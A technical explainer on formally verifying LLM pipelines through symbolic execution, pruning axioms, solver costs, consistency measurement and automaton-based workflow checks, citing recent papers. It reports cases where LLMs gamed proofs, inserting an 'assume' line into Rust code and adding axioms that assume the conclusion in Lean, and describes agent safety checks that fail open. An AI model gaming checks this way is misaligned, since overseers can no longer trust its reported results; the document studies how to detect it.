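The two sound axioms leave the shop with five eighths of its paths. If the shop adds questions that no axiom mentions, that fraction stays the same, but the number of paths doubles with each question. An axiom that excludes one of the four combinations of two answers removes a quarter of the paths. Two such axioms on separate pairs of questions leave 9/16 of the paths, and three leave 27/64, which is less than half, so it takes three to offset the doubling from one new question.

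Other axioms remove far more. The table compares four sets of axioms for pipelines with 20 and 40 yes/no answers.

| Axioms | Paths, 20 answers | Paths, 40 answers | Effect of one more question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048,576 | 1,099,511,627,776 | × 2 |
| Separate pairs, at most one yes in each | 59,049 | 3,486,784,401 | × 1.73 on average |
| No two adjacent yeses | 17,711 | 267,914,296 | × about 1.62 |
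| Each yes implies yes to the next question | 21 | 41 | + 1 |
| Exactly one yes | 20 | 40 | + 1 |

Each exclusive pair allows three combinations, and the pairs are independent, so ten pairs give 3^10 = 59,049 paths. In effect, each question multiplies the number of paths by the square root of 3 instead of by 2.

Under the rule against adjacent yeses, a permitted list of k answers is either a permitted list of k − 1 answers followed by "no", or a permitted list of k − 2 answers followed by "no, yes". The number of permitted lists of each length is therefore the sum of the numbers for the two previous lengths. These are Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor of about 1.62 with each added answer.

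Both sets of axioms lower the base of the exponential, but the number of paths still grows exponentially because each answer constrains only its neighbours. For example, if all the odd-numbered answers among the 20 are no, the ten even-numbered ones can take any values without creating two adjacent yeses. That alone gives 2^10 = 1,024 paths, and the number doubles with every two questions added.

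A chain of implications consists of 19 axioms about neighbouring questions, as does the rule against adjacent yeses. In the chain, one yes forces every later answer to be yes, so each permitted list is a run of noes followed by a run of yeses, and there are only 21 such lists. Under the rule against adjacent yeses, a yes fixes only its immediate neighbours and a no fixes nothing. The number of axioms is therefore a poor guide to how many branches they remove.

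When axioms remove nearly every branch, the questions could often have been combined into one. If exactly one of 20 categories applies, a single question with 20 labels can replace a separate question for each category. A chain such as "over €10?", "over €20?" can become one question about the price band. The code then enforces the constraint, so the verifier needs no axiom. In a well-designed pipeline, the remaining axioms are probably mostly local ones, which delay path explosion but don't prevent it.

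### What the verifier assumes and what it proves

The verifier assumes the axioms and has to prove the specification. Both are formulas over the same symbols, so they are easy to mix up. He and colleagues separate them by adding tool postconditions to the description of a state and turning policy rules into assertions that must hold at the end of every path. In one example, airline policy lets the agent cancel a reservation only after confirming that the passenger hasn't flown. An LLM's plan omits this step, so the assertion fails and the verifier rejects the plan.

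A proof is circular if its axioms include the specification it is meant to prove. Suppose a programming error makes the shop's code open a carrier claim when N or L is yes, so that customers who threaten legal action also trigger one. With the axiom N → ¬D, the engine finds eight paths where the customer threatens legal action over a damaged item and the code both opens a claim and issues a label. If the verifier instead takes "the pipeline never opens a claim and issues a label for the same message" as an axiom, those eight paths contradict it, so the engine drops them and reports that the faulty code is safe. A useful precaution is to let axioms mention only the model's answers, not the pipeline's actions.

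LLMs that write proofs sometimes make this mistake. In an example from *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026), a function has to return whether every number in a list is below a threshold. Instead of proving that the function does this, the LLM assumed it in an "assume" line at the end of the function. Verus, a verifier for the Rust programming language, always accepts such code, so the paper's system compares the assumption keywords in the program before and after the LLM's edit. A reviewer can similarly check a pipeline's axioms against an approved list.

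The shop's real proof relies heavily on one axiom, though it isn't circular. If the code is correct, the pipeline breaks the rule exactly when N and D are both yes, so the axiom N → ¬D is all the specification needs. The proof therefore depends on whether the model's answers satisfy that axiom. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) has a solver test for similar cases. For a rule of the form "if p, then q", the test checks whether the domain constraints permit p without q. If they don't, the constraints alone exclude every violation, and a reviewer should ask for evidence that the constraints are true.

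### Contradictory axioms

If the axioms contradict each other, no path satisfies them, so the engine drops every branch, finds no violations, and reports any claim as proved.

Axioms that each look reasonable can still conflict. *LTLGuard* (2026), which translates requirements into temporal logic, gives an example with three rules: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. Any two can hold together (the first two are both true if nobody makes a request), but all three can't, and a solver reports the conflict. With the second rule reworded as "requests are never granted", one version of the system translated each rule correctly but joined them with "or" instead of "and". The resulting formula is satisfiable, so the solver no longer detects the conflict.

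*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a mathematical error that an LLM reviewer missed. An LLM had formalized a statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, and a translation back into English seemed faithful to the original. A review of the proof then found that two hypotheses, one about the ordering of the zeros and one about the completeness of the list, contradicted each other. The project now replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless symbol and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and the most likely reason is a contradiction among the hypotheses.

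A more direct test for a pipeline is to ask the solver for one path that satisfies the axioms. If the solver reports that none exists, the verifier must discard the proof. *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) builds this test into a system that checks records against an organization's requirements through a series of yes/no questions. Users can supply constraints between the answers, such as that a reference can't have a URL unless the reference exists. Before it checks any record, the system rejects constraints that no set of answers can satisfy. If recorded answers later contradict the constraints, it does not authorize any conclusion.

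Looking for a surviving path works better than looking for a contradiction. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,716 Rust files with contracts written by LLMs. Any program satisfies a contract whose precondition can never be true, so the study used Verus to try to prove that each precondition was equivalent to "false". A successful proof confirms the defect, but a failed attempt or a timeout doesn't show that the precondition can be met. A surviving path does show this, and a person can read it to see whether it describes a plausible customer. Of the files that Verus accepted, only 42.3% had no flags after three checks. The other two checks tested the contracts on examples and compared them with reference contracts, so the figure doesn't measure vacuity alone.

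Axioms that leave at least one path can still wrongly remove others. Suppose one of the shop's developers writes N → ¬D, and a colleague who takes "damaged" to mean "anything wrong with the delivery" writes N → D. Together the axioms force N to be no. Thirty-two paths survive, so the test passes, but none of them involves a lost parcel, and the engine can prove that the pipeline never opens a carrier claim. If the shop later sends only lost-parcel messages to this pipeline and adds N as an axiom, no path is left, and the engine proves both that the pipeline always opens a claim and that it never does.

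The verifier should therefore check that at least one path survives through each branch that matters to the specification. In the shop, that means at least one path with N = yes and at least one with D = yes. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* applies the same idea to individual rules and flags any whose condition can never hold.

### What the solver costs

Each query to the solver is a satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, and no known algorithm for it avoids exponential time in the worst case. Pruning could therefore just move the exponential work from the paths into the solver. The shop's axioms are far from that worst case because each excludes one combination of two answers, and known algorithms solve formulas built only from such constraints in time proportional to the formula's length. An axiom about three answers, such as "a customer who has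 sent the item back reports damage or wants an exchange", falls outside this class, although solvers usually handle a few dozen yes/no symbols quickly.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) gives a solving time of seconds for its small formulas. Its solver searches all agent sessions up to a fixed length for a violation. The method treats the LLM as an adversary that can send anything, so it needs no axioms about the LLM's answers.

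With simple axioms, the number of queries is a bigger problem than the difficulty of each one. For 40 answers in 20 exclusive pairs, the engine makes about 10.5 billion queries if it asks the two questions in each pair consecutively. At a millisecond per query, that takes 121 days. Without the axioms, it would take about 70 years. Giving the solver all the paths as one formula avoids the separate queries, but that is a form of merging.

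Axioms about numbers and text make each query harder to solve. Bailey and Nicholas call constraint solving the main bottleneck of symbolic execution, and cite multiplication of unknowns and floating-point arithmetic as difficult cases. *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code* (2026) shows how much code in ordinary programs such constraints can keep an engine from reaching. Its system uses an LLM to write extra code that helps the solver handle the difficult parts, and covers 28.5% to 115.2% more code than the best traditional engine it was compared with.

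Quantified axioms, which make a claim about every object of some kind, may leave the solver running forever. A verifier might write "for every message m, N(m) implies not D(m)", where N and D are uninterpreted functions, meaning the solver knows only that equal inputs give equal outputs. *LLM-Guided Quantified SMT Solving over Uninterpreted Functions* (Lv, Dong and colleagues, 2026) explains that such formulas are undecidable when they also involve non-linear arithmetic, so no algorithm can answer all of them.

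Solvers have trouble even with simple cases. Suppose that f(2x) = 2x and g(2x) = 2x for every real number x. Every real number is twice some real number, so f and g are the same function. But solvers often time out when checking whether f(x) = g(x) for all x, because the axioms give the functions' values only at points of the form 2x, and the solvers try one point after another. Z3 solved 80% more benchmark problems when Lv and colleagues had an LLM propose definitions for the unknown functions. The improvement was greatest on satisfiable formulas, so it would probably be smaller for pruning, which requires proofs that formulas are unsatisfiable.

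A verifier can usually avoid quantifiers. The shop's pipeline reads one message per run, so the formula N → ¬D is enough. For a run that reads ten messages, the verifier can write out the axiom ten times, once for each message.

### Policies compiled into yes/no questions

Some published systems closely resemble the shop's pipeline. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) turns a written policy into a program that asks a small model narrow questions, called predicates, most of which have yes/no answers. Ordinary functions count words or pick out passages, and Python code selects which questions to ask about which text and combines the answers into a verdict. The code can make one question depend on the answer to another. LLM agents revise the program for up to eight rounds, while other agents write new test cases where the program seems likely to depart from the policy.

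With GPT-5.4 nano answering the questions, SCOPE scored between 0.78 and 0.87 on four tasks, compared with 0.38 to 0.60 when the same model received each policy as a single prompt. Weaker models tended to need programs with more predicates, so a company that uses a smaller model to save money may have more branches to verify.

One program checks whether a customer support agent made the right decision about handing a conversation over to a person. It checks whether the customer raised the same unresolved request at least three times and whether the agent's last reply connected the customer to a person. The agent acted correctly if the two answers match. The two answers give four possible paths, and each contains between 69 and 74 of the 286 test conversations, according to human labels. Since all four combinations occur, no true axiom can remove any of the paths.

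Axioms can prune more branches in another program, which audits an automated critic that accepts or rejects fitness coaching messages. In an intermediate version of the program, one predicate checks whether the message follows all five of the rubric's qualitative rules, such as not being judgmental. A second predicate checks, for each reason the critic gave, whether the message really breaks the rule cited. If the message follows every rule, none of those reasons can be valid.

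Suppose a message exceeds the word limit, and the critic rejected it but cited three qualitative rules. The program checks whether the message follows the rules, then checks the three complaints in turn until it finds an invalid one. The second check can end in four ways, so the program has 2 × 4 = 8 paths. The axiom "a message that follows the rules has no valid complaint against it" removes three of the four paths on which the message follows the rules, leaving five paths in all. On one of the removed paths, the program accepts all three complaints against a message it has just found to follow the rules. If the small model ever gives those answers, the axiom removes a real error from the analysis.

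Mazza and Levi found another fault in this program by having an LLM write a difficult test case. When the critic complains that a message has too many sentences, the program checks the number of sentences but not the evidence the critic cites. A formal specification could expose this fault without the test case. But Mazza and Levi judge the program by a strong LLM's reading of the policy, and call verifying such programs an open problem.

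No published work appears to measure how many branches axioms remove in a deployed LLM pipeline. Khosravi and Huo come closest, since their system accepts constraints between yes/no answers, but none of the 938 tasks in their benchmark includes any. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) suggests that LLMs could identify impossible paths in ordinary programs early enough to prune them, but leaves the idea to future work. A verifier would still need a solver to confirm that each path is impossible, because a mistake could remove a real one.

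The case for pruning therefore rests on derivation and on results from ordinary programs, and those results give reason for caution about scale. *Worst-Case Symbolic Constraints Analysis and Generalisation with Large Language Models* (Koh, Noller et al., 2025) discusses two earlier tools that look for the inputs on which a program runs slowest. The tools use small inputs to identify which branches lead to slow runs, then follow only similar branches on larger inputs. Koh and colleagues conclude that both tools are still limited by exponential growth and the computation needed to solve constraints. They estimate that an exhaustive analysis of QuickSort on a list of 30 items would have to explore about a billion paths.

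## Checking that the model's outputs obey the axioms

Pruning requires the model's answers to obey the axiom "an item that never arrived is not damaged." The axiom is true of parcels, but a model can still answer yes to both questions. Let n and d stand for the facts (the item never arrived, the item arrived damaged), while N and D remain the model's answers. Then n → ¬d is an axiom about the world and N → ¬D is an axiom about outputs. The engine uses only N → ¬D.

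The first statement implies the second only if we also assume that the model never gives a false yes to either question (N → n and D → d). Suppose N is yes. Then n is true, so d is false by the world axiom, and D must be no because a yes would be false.

False noes don't matter here, since they can't make both answers yes, but they do matter for other axioms. Suppose the shop also asked whether the item arrived (A) and wanted the axiom "sent back implies arrived", B → A. The world axiom b → a guarantees B → A only if the model never outputs a false yes for B or a false no for A.

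Every real model gives some false yeses, but their rates limit how often its outputs break the axiom. If the model answers yes to both questions, at least one answer is false, so the share of messages with two yeses can't exceed the sum of the two false-yes rates. If each rate is 0.5%, the outputs break the axiom on at most 1% of messages.

### How often models contradict themselves

*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) measured a problem close to the shop's. The researchers asked models in one prompt whether they could verify a claim and in another whether they could refute it. "Verified implies not refuted" has the same form as N → ¬D. They used 400 claims from each of two question-answering benchmarks, GPQA and SimpleQA. On average across six models and three prompt styles, the models both verified and refuted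 about 30% of the claims.

The rate depended heavily on the model. On SimpleQA with one style of prompt, it averaged 59.0% for the GPT models, 52.9% for Llama and 19.6% for Claude. A shop that changes its model supplier therefore can't assume that an axiom still holds. The models tested were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 4 and smaller relatives, all well behind the current frontier, and the benchmarks are hard. Whether a customer's parcel arrived is usually an easier question, so the shop's rate is probably much lower.

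Contradiction rates are higher on moral questions. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) gave each model three versions of the same scenario within one school of ethics and translated the responses into logical statements. Between almost none and 78% of response pairs contradicted each other, depending on the scenario and the school. The models were small (Mistral-7B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B). The three versions also raised slightly different moral tensions, so some of the disagreement may be reasonable. The result is only weak evidence about yes/no questions of fact.

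### Building the axiom in

The shop can replace the separate questions for N and D with one: did the item never arrive, arrive damaged, or neither? The code sets N to yes if the label is "never arrived" and D to yes if it is "arrived damaged". Since the answer is a single label, N and D can't both be yes, so N → ¬D holds for every oracle.

The same method can cover the axiom N → ¬B, which excludes sending back an item that never arrived. The question then needs five labels: never arrived, damaged and sent back, damaged and kept, undamaged and sent back, undamaged and kept. Combined with the three remaining yes/no questions, these labels give 5 × 8 = 40 paths, the same number that pruning left, but without any assumption about the model. The code still needs a branch for replies that match no label.

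The drawback is that the customer with one lost parcel and one broken one now fits two labels. The model can return only one, so the code never receives the other.

### Checking the axiom in code

Alternatively, the shop can keep its six questions and test the answers before it acts on them:

```
if (N and D) or (N and B) or (R and E):
    send_to_person(message)
else:
    act_on(answers)
```

The three axioms permit 30 of the 64 combinations. The other 34 all go to a person, so the engine can treat them as a single reject branch, which leaves 31 paths to verify. The code can send unreadable replies down the same branch. The engine verifies the 30 permitted paths as before, then confirms that the reject branch neither opens a carrier claim nor issues a return label. The proof holds whatever the model outputs, including after an update or when a customer is hostile.

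A false axiom is also much less dangerous when it is checked than when it is assumed. Assuming the false refund axiom, ¬(R ∧ E), hid paths on which the code could send both a refund and a replacement. If the code checks the axiom instead, it can't send both, because it passes messages from customers who would accept either remedy to staff. If 3% of 10,000 daily messages come from such customers, staff must read 300 extra messages a day. Dropping this axiom from the check leaves 40 + 1 = 41 paths.

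Like any exit check, this one has to run before the actions that depend on it. It is ordinary code, so the engine can also prove that every path to those actions goes through it.

### Measuring the axiom

If the shop neither builds in the axiom nor checks it, it can still estimate how often the model violates the axiom. Let p be the probability that a message gets contradictory answers. The chance of seeing no violation in 300 independent runs is (1 − p)^300, which is less than 5% if p is 1% or more. So 300 runs without a violation put p below 1% at 95% confidence.

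Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives an approximate upper limit on the violation rate. A limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs, and 0.01% takes about 30,000. A single violation in 300 runs raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. For a shop that handles 10,000 messages a day, a 1% limit still allows up to 100 contradictions daily.

The runs must be independent samples of the messages the shop will receive. Running the model 300 times on one message measures its behavior only on that message, and 300 paraphrases of ten messages give much less information than 300 separate messages. Violations in rare cases are also easy to miss. If the model answers yes to N for only 15 of the 300 messages, only those 15 could have violated the axiom, and 15 clean results limit the violation rate among such messages only to about 18%.

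The figure also doesn't cover hostile customers, who can deliberately write messages that contradict themselves. If someone writes "it never arrived, and it arrived broken", a model that answers yes to both questions has read the message correctly. The figure doesn't carry over to a new model, a new prompt or a different kind of customer either.

With a measured axiom, the proof covers only runs in which the answers obey it. The shop can claim that every such run meets the specification, and that fewer than about 1% of runs like those tested fall outside the proof. If a pipeline has several measured stages, the shop has to add up their failure rates. Measurement is useful even when the code checks the axiom, because it predicts how many messages staff will have to handle.

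### What existing agent software enforces

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how programs constrain their model calls. The study covers 496 call sites, the places where a program calls a model and uses the reply, in 40 popular open-source agent systems with 13.4 million lines of code. The replies matter to verification because 48% of them reached a branch or ran as code. People never saw 73% of those replies.

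LLM agents did most of the analysis, and three of the researchers reviewed their work, making 17,428 judgments. For each task that a call performed, one agent described what the call had to achieve. A second agent used only that description to derive the constraints the program should enforce. A third extracted the constraints actually in the code, and a fourth compared the two lists. Keeping the second agent away from the code matters because someone who reads the code first may accept its omissions as intended.

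Weng and colleagues sorted 5,017 existing constraints by how strongly the program enforced them. The table also shows what each level would mean for the shop's rule against two yeses.

| Level | How it works | The shop's version | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | The prompt asks the model to comply | An instruction never to answer yes to both | about 22% |
| Code-checked | Code tests the value and rejects or repairs it | The reject branch | 70.5% |
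| Capability-bound | The design makes a violation impossible | One question with separate labels | 7.6% |

An instruction in the prompt doesn't justify pruning, so the shop would have to measure whether the model follows it. Of the constraints on the request itself, 67% appeared only in the prompt. Code can't check some instructions, such as to reason carefully, but it can always test form, which 268 of the prompt-only constraints across all phases concerned. TradingAgents, a financial system, asks its model for at most eight market indicators with exact names, but the code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

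The programs had code checks before and after the call at 82% of sites, but only 5.3% of sites met every constraint on the independently derived list, and the median site met a third of them. Most often, a check existed but covered only some values or paths.

STORM, a system that writes research articles, prompts a model to say whether a topic is appropriate by answering either "Yes." or "No" with a reason. The code tests only whether the reply starts with "No", so it approves the topic if the model replies with a lowercase "no" or refuses to answer. A verifier could easily repeat this mistake by treating the model as an oracle that returns yes or no, which matches the prompt but misses these replies. To cover them, the formal model has to follow the code that reads the reply.

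Some checks allow an action when they fail, and others return a decision that is never used. In Gemini CLI, a coding agent, an optional safety check uses a model to judge whether a tool call complies with a policy. Five of the check's six return paths allow the call, including those for an empty reply, an unreadable reply and a failed request to the model. In Skyvern, which operates web browsers, a policy check denied a click in every test run, but the code that performed the click never read the decision.

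The 5.3% figure overstates the danger. The expected constraints are a reconstruction, and other analysts might choose different ones. Weng and colleagues also screened out 83% of the 1,697 gaps they found because, for example, a later check stopped the bad value or nothing used it. Of the 60 faults that seemed exploitable, they triggered 38, mostly with DeepSeek's V4 Flash model. One of the 38 needed no attacker. In all five runs, JARVIS, a general-purpose assistant, chose a tool that was not among the candidates because the model invented identifiers that happened to exist elsewhere in the catalogue. A list of options in a prompt therefore becomes a built-in axiom only when the code enforces it.

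Small code changes stopped the original exploit in all 38 cases, but only 23 of the changes fully fixed the fault. Some of the rest would have required judging meaning, which can't be done with a simple rule.

### Checking free text against rules

The shop's check is easy because its answers are already yes or no. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RVLLM*, check free-text answers against rules while the pipeline runs. Their specification language, ESL, lets an expert define predicates in plain English and connect them with "if … then" rules. One rule comes from Singapore's railway regulations:

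InRailway(x) ⇒ ¬ChewGum(x)

Here InRailway(x) means that person x is on railway premises, and ChewGum(x) means that x chews gum or tries to. A language model acting as a reader finds the people and objects in the text and marks each predicate true, false or unknown.

The software then rewrites each rule into simpler ones with several conditions on the left and one conclusion on the right. It applies them by forward chaining. Whenever all the conditions of a rule are true, it marks the conclusion true and looks for more rules that now apply. It reports a contradiction if a statement becomes both true and false. If the answers for N and D are both yes, the shop's rule N ⇒ ¬D makes D false in the first step, which contradicts the yes for D.

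If forward chaining reaches a conclusion that isn't in the text, the software queries the original model about it. Suppose the model outputs that 15.12 is greater than 15.2. One rule is that multiplying both sides by a positive number preserves their order, so multiplying by 10 leads to the conclusion that 151.2 is greater than 152. The software queries the model about this conclusion, and a "no" contradicts the first answer.

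Zhang and colleagues tried the method on three tasks. The first used 304 short scenarios, 280 of which broke the railway regulations. A researcher spent three days writing 31 of the 53 regulations as ESL rules. Across 13 models, the share of violations detected rose by 15.7 to 50.2 percentage points. GPT-4.1's detection rate rose from 57.7% to 81.1%. The combined system reported a violation if either the model or the rules found one, so adding the rules could raise both detections and false alarms but lower neither. The share of safe scenarios classified correctly fell for six models, by up to 17.4 points, though there were only 24 such scenarios.

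The second task was to compare 100 pairs of numbers. The method flagged inconsistencies in one comparison for Qwen Plus, two for GPT-4.1, 31 for DeepSeek-V3 and 44 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. It missed a wrong comparison only four times, all with the two smaller GPT-4.1 models, and flagged correct comparisons 14 times. It failed on all 100 questions with the smallest Qwen model, which couldn't do the reading step.

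In the third task, 12 models solved 40 inequalities from school examinations, and the rules covered three common kinds of error. The method detected 45 of the 144 wrong solutions with DeepSeek-V3 as the reader and 23 with Qwen 2.5 (32B). The difference comes from the reader, since the rules and the logic were the same.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably read more accurately. Even so, forward chaining can reason correctly from the statements it receives and still miss a violation, because the model reading the text left out the statement that matters. A clean result from this method therefore doesn't prove that free text obeys an axiom. Where the task allows it, asking for a fixed label avoids the reading step.

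### Reasoning with contradictory answers

A pipeline that gathers thousands of answers into a knowledge base can't discard them all when two disagree. But in classical logic, a contradiction lets a solver prove any statement. Paraconsistent logics avoid this, so a contradiction about one drug, for example, doesn't affect conclusions about another.

Allen and colleagues give each claim two values, one for whether the model verified it and one for whether the model refuted it. The four usual results are true, false, both (a "glut") and neither (a "gap"). The logic then combines these pairs, so "P and Q" counts as verified if the model verified both parts, and as refuted if it refuted either. "Not P" swaps the two values. If P is a glut and Q is true, "P and Q" is also a glut, but Q remains true.

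They prove that their reasoning system stays sound and complete when an LLM supplies the values, provided that the system stores the LLM's first answer about each claim and reuses it. Soundness here means that conclusions follow from the stored answers, not that the answers are true. Storing the answers also hides any variation between calls.

In a demonstration, Allen and colleagues applied the method to 228 statements about medicines and 712 more inferred from them using the rules. The system found 92 gluts, including inferences that opioids are not addictive and that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma. These gluts did not stop it from reasoning about everything else.

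The method does not reduce the number of branches. If the shop allowed four results for each of its six questions, it would have 4^6 = 4,096 paths instead of 64. Its code would still have to handle gluts, and sending the message to a person is again the obvious choice. Paraconsistent reasoning suits pipelines that derive many conclusions from stored answers, where a single reject branch would stop too much useful work.

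### Errors in the axioms

An axiom can also be wrong because someone translated it badly. Dantas and colleagues report accuracy of only 24.8% to 34.2% for translations from English into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. The lower figure comes from *Planetarium* (2024), which found that 94.4% of GPT-4o's translations were valid PDDL but only 24.8% described the right problem. The benchmark covered three artificial settings, such as stacking blocks, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so the figure is a poor estimate of what current models can do. But the result does show that passing a syntax check is weak evidence that a translation is correct.

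In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) report newer results for propositional logic, the kind of formula the shop's axioms use. They tested 11 open-weight models and counted the combinations of values each translation permitted. A translation that permits too many combinations leaves spurious paths, while one that permits too few removes real paths.

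Precision and recall distinguish these errors. Precision is the share of the combinations the translation permits that the correct formula also permits. Recall is the share of the correct combinations that the translation keeps, so soundness depends on recall. The shop's two sound axioms permit 40 combinations, and adding the refund axiom leaves 30 of them. The result has a precision of 1 but a recall of 30/40 = 0.75.

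The best model overall, gpt-oss-120b, averaged 0.981 recall on logic puzzles, 0.838 on a new benchmark of 18 practical tasks, and 0.400 on combinatorial problems. Recall was generally higher than precision, so the errors tended to be safer ones. More detailed descriptions helped, and with its best settings the same model matched the experts' formula on 16 of the 18 practical tasks. Bortolotti and colleagues supplied the variables and their meanings, which made the models' task easier, and they didn't test the leading closed models.

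In the worst case from those trials, a translation by the smaller Qwen3-8B kept only 2% of the valid combinations for one task. An engine that pruned paths using this translation as an axiom would drop 98% of the real paths and might still report a proof.

A proof checker doesn't catch such errors. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 reasoning problems into Lean and prove them. When the models did both in one step, they mostly reported failure instead of forcing a proof. But when a first step set the axioms and a second wrote the proof, GPT-5 added axioms in the second step in 107 of 909 runs, and more than half of these additions assumed the conclusion. Comparing the axioms before and after the second step reveals the additions.

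DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated the premises in the first step, so comparing the axioms did not reveal these errors. In another test, where it did both steps at once, it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and a second LLM that reviewed the translations missed the mistake. Kim and colleagues conclude that a high rate of accepted proofs is not evidence that the translations are faithful.

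For a pipeline with a few axioms, people can compare each formula with the sentence it represents and test the formula on real messages. If staff keep receiving messages through the reject branch that the model answered correctly, one of the axioms is probably too strict.

### Consistent answers can all be wrong

Suppose a customer writes, "My parcel never came. I want my money back." The correct answers are yes to R (refund) and N (never arrived) and no to the other four. Now suppose the model gets all six wrong, answering no to R and N and yes to E (wants an exchange), D (received a damaged item), B (has sent it back) and L (threatens legal action). These answers satisfy all three axioms, pass the check and meet the specification. The code then issues a return label for an item the customer never received.

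A contradiction proves that at least one answer or axiom is wrong, but answers can be consistent and still wrong. Even a model that answers no to every question would pass a 300-run test for contradictions. In the inequality task, the better reader missed 99 of 144 wrong solutions, many because no rule covered the error. Allen and colleagues discarded every glut and gap, and their larger models still scored only 0.70 on GPQA and 0.74 on SimpleQA, on an accuracy scale where 1 is perfect.

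To measure accuracy, the shop needs messages that people have labeled with the correct answers. It should also be careful about asking the model again until the answers agree. Suppose the model answers yes to both N and D for a message about a damaged item, then answers yes to N and no to D on the second attempt. The answers now pass the check, and the code opens a carrier claim for a parcel that arrived. A person who received the message after the first attempt could have corrected the mistake.

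## Merging paths that rejoin

An engine that prunes still explores the surviving paths one at a time, and their number grows exponentially if the axioms are mostly local. But many of these paths soon rejoin. For example, the shop's code runs the same next line whether or not it adds an apology to its reply, and the specification doesn't mention apologies. The verifier can merge the two paths, treating them as one, because their states are equivalent under the specification.

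### Counting states instead of paths

In a 20-stage pipeline, each stage might make one model call with three possible outcomes, all of which lead to the next stage. This pipeline has 3^20 = 3,486,784,401 paths, but its graph has only 20 × 3 = 60 outcome nodes and 19 × 9 = 171 edges connecting one stage's outcomes to the next.

Searching this graph shows whether any path reaches a given step. The shop's rule concerns two actions, so checking it also requires knowing whether the code opened a carrier claim earlier, which a node doesn't record. A finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and moves between them as events occur, can track this. The shop's rule needs four states: neither action so far, only claim opened, only label issued, and both. A path that reaches "both" violates the rule.

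The verifier searches over combinations of a node and an automaton state, of which there are at most 60 × 4 = 240. If two paths reach the same node with the automaton in the same state, they have the same possible continuations, and the same ones break the rule, so the search visits each combination only once. At a millisecond each, 240 combinations take a quarter of a second, while the 3.5 billion paths would take 40 days. A 21st stage would triple the number of paths but add at most 12 combinations.

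### Agentproof

*Agentproof* runs this kind of search on real workflow software. It first extracts the graph from the objects a developer's program creates, which differ between the four frameworks it supports. LangGraph programs add nodes and edges explicitly. CrewAI programs supply a list of tasks and a setting that determines how they connect. In AutoGen, the edges come from the order in which agents speak in a group chat, and in Google ADK they come from agents nested inside sequential, parallel and loop agents. Agentproof converts all of these to one format, in which every node has a type such as model call, tool, router or human approval. With SPIN, a general-purpose model checker, a developer would have to write a model of the workflow by hand, about 60 lines for an eight-node email workflow.

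Six checks then examine the structure of the graph:

- the entry leads to every exit;
- every node that the entry leads to can itself lead to an exit;
- every node except an exit has an outgoing edge;
- every edge out of a router has the label "conditional";
- the graph contains a human approval step;
- every tool node names its tools.

The approval check is weak because a graph passes it even if the approval step is on one branch and the sensitive tool is on another. An optional version deletes all the approval steps and tests whether the entry still leads to a sensitive tool. If it does, some path reaches that tool without approval.

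Developers write rules about the order of events as temporal policies, which can take seven forms. Agentproof compiles each policy into an automaton.

| Policy | Automaton states |
|---|---|
| a never happens | 2 |
| After a, b happens before a happens again | 3 |
| a holds at every step until b happens | 3 |
| After a, b happens within k steps | k + 2 |
| After a, a chain of further events happens in order before a happens again | events in the chain + 1 |
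| Two policies both hold | product of the two counts |
| At least one of two policies holds | product of the two counts |

The shop's rule takes the last form because it requires that the pipeline either never opens a claim or never issues a label. Each half needs two states, so the compiled automaton has the four states described above. Combining policies with "and" also multiplies their states, so ten three-state policies would produce an automaton with 3^10 = 59,049 states. Checking the ten separately requires only 30 states in total and gives the same answer.

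The product search then explores the graph and the automaton together:

```
to_visit = [(entry, initial automaton state)]
while to_visit is not empty:
    take a pair (v, q) from to_visit
    q2 = the automaton's state after the event at v
    if q2 is a violation state:
        print the steps that led here
    for each edge from v to u:
        if (u, q2) is new:
            add (u, q2) to to_visit
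```

The search records which pair led to which, so for any violation it can print a witness trace, the path that led there. The structural checks print traces as well. In one email workflow, the developer added a drafting step for normal-priority messages but did not connect it to the sending step. The trace runs from the start through the classifier, the router and the normal-priority handler to the drafting step, where the run stops. A test would find this fault only if it included a normal-priority email.

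The evaluation used 18 workflows, averaging about eight nodes each. The researchers wrote them to include typical faults, so the results show what the tool can detect but not how common the faults are. Five workflows had structural defects: two had dead ends, one had an exit that no run could reach, one had wrongly labelled router edges, and one had a tool node that named no tool. Ten had no human approval step, which is a fault only if the task needs approval. The paper counts one of the ten as a false alarm and reports a precision of 0.75 for the check, which implies that three were clear faults and the other six were debatable.

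The product search checked 15 policies against all 18 workflows. It found every violation that appeared in ten random runs of each workflow, and one that those runs missed. The largest search covered only 24 combinations.

The structural checks took 0.04 milliseconds on a graph of 50 nodes, 4 milliseconds on 1,000 nodes and 105 milliseconds on 5,000. The last graph took 26 times as long as the second with only five times as many nodes, because two of the checks scan the edges inefficiently. These timings exclude the product search, but that should be fast too, since a four-state automaton and a graph of 5,000 nodes give at most 20,000 combinations.

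*Agentproof* proves that the product search is sound, provided the extracted graph is correct. The extractor got every node and edge right in 27 test cases, but these used simplified stand-ins for framework objects, and real programs vary more. In LangGraph workflows, the extractor identifies a human approval step by the word "human" in the node's name. It would miss a step called "manager_approval", causing a false alarm, and could accept one called "human_readable_summary", which might hide a missing approval. If a framework changes its graph during a run, the result no longer holds unless Agentproof checks the new graph.

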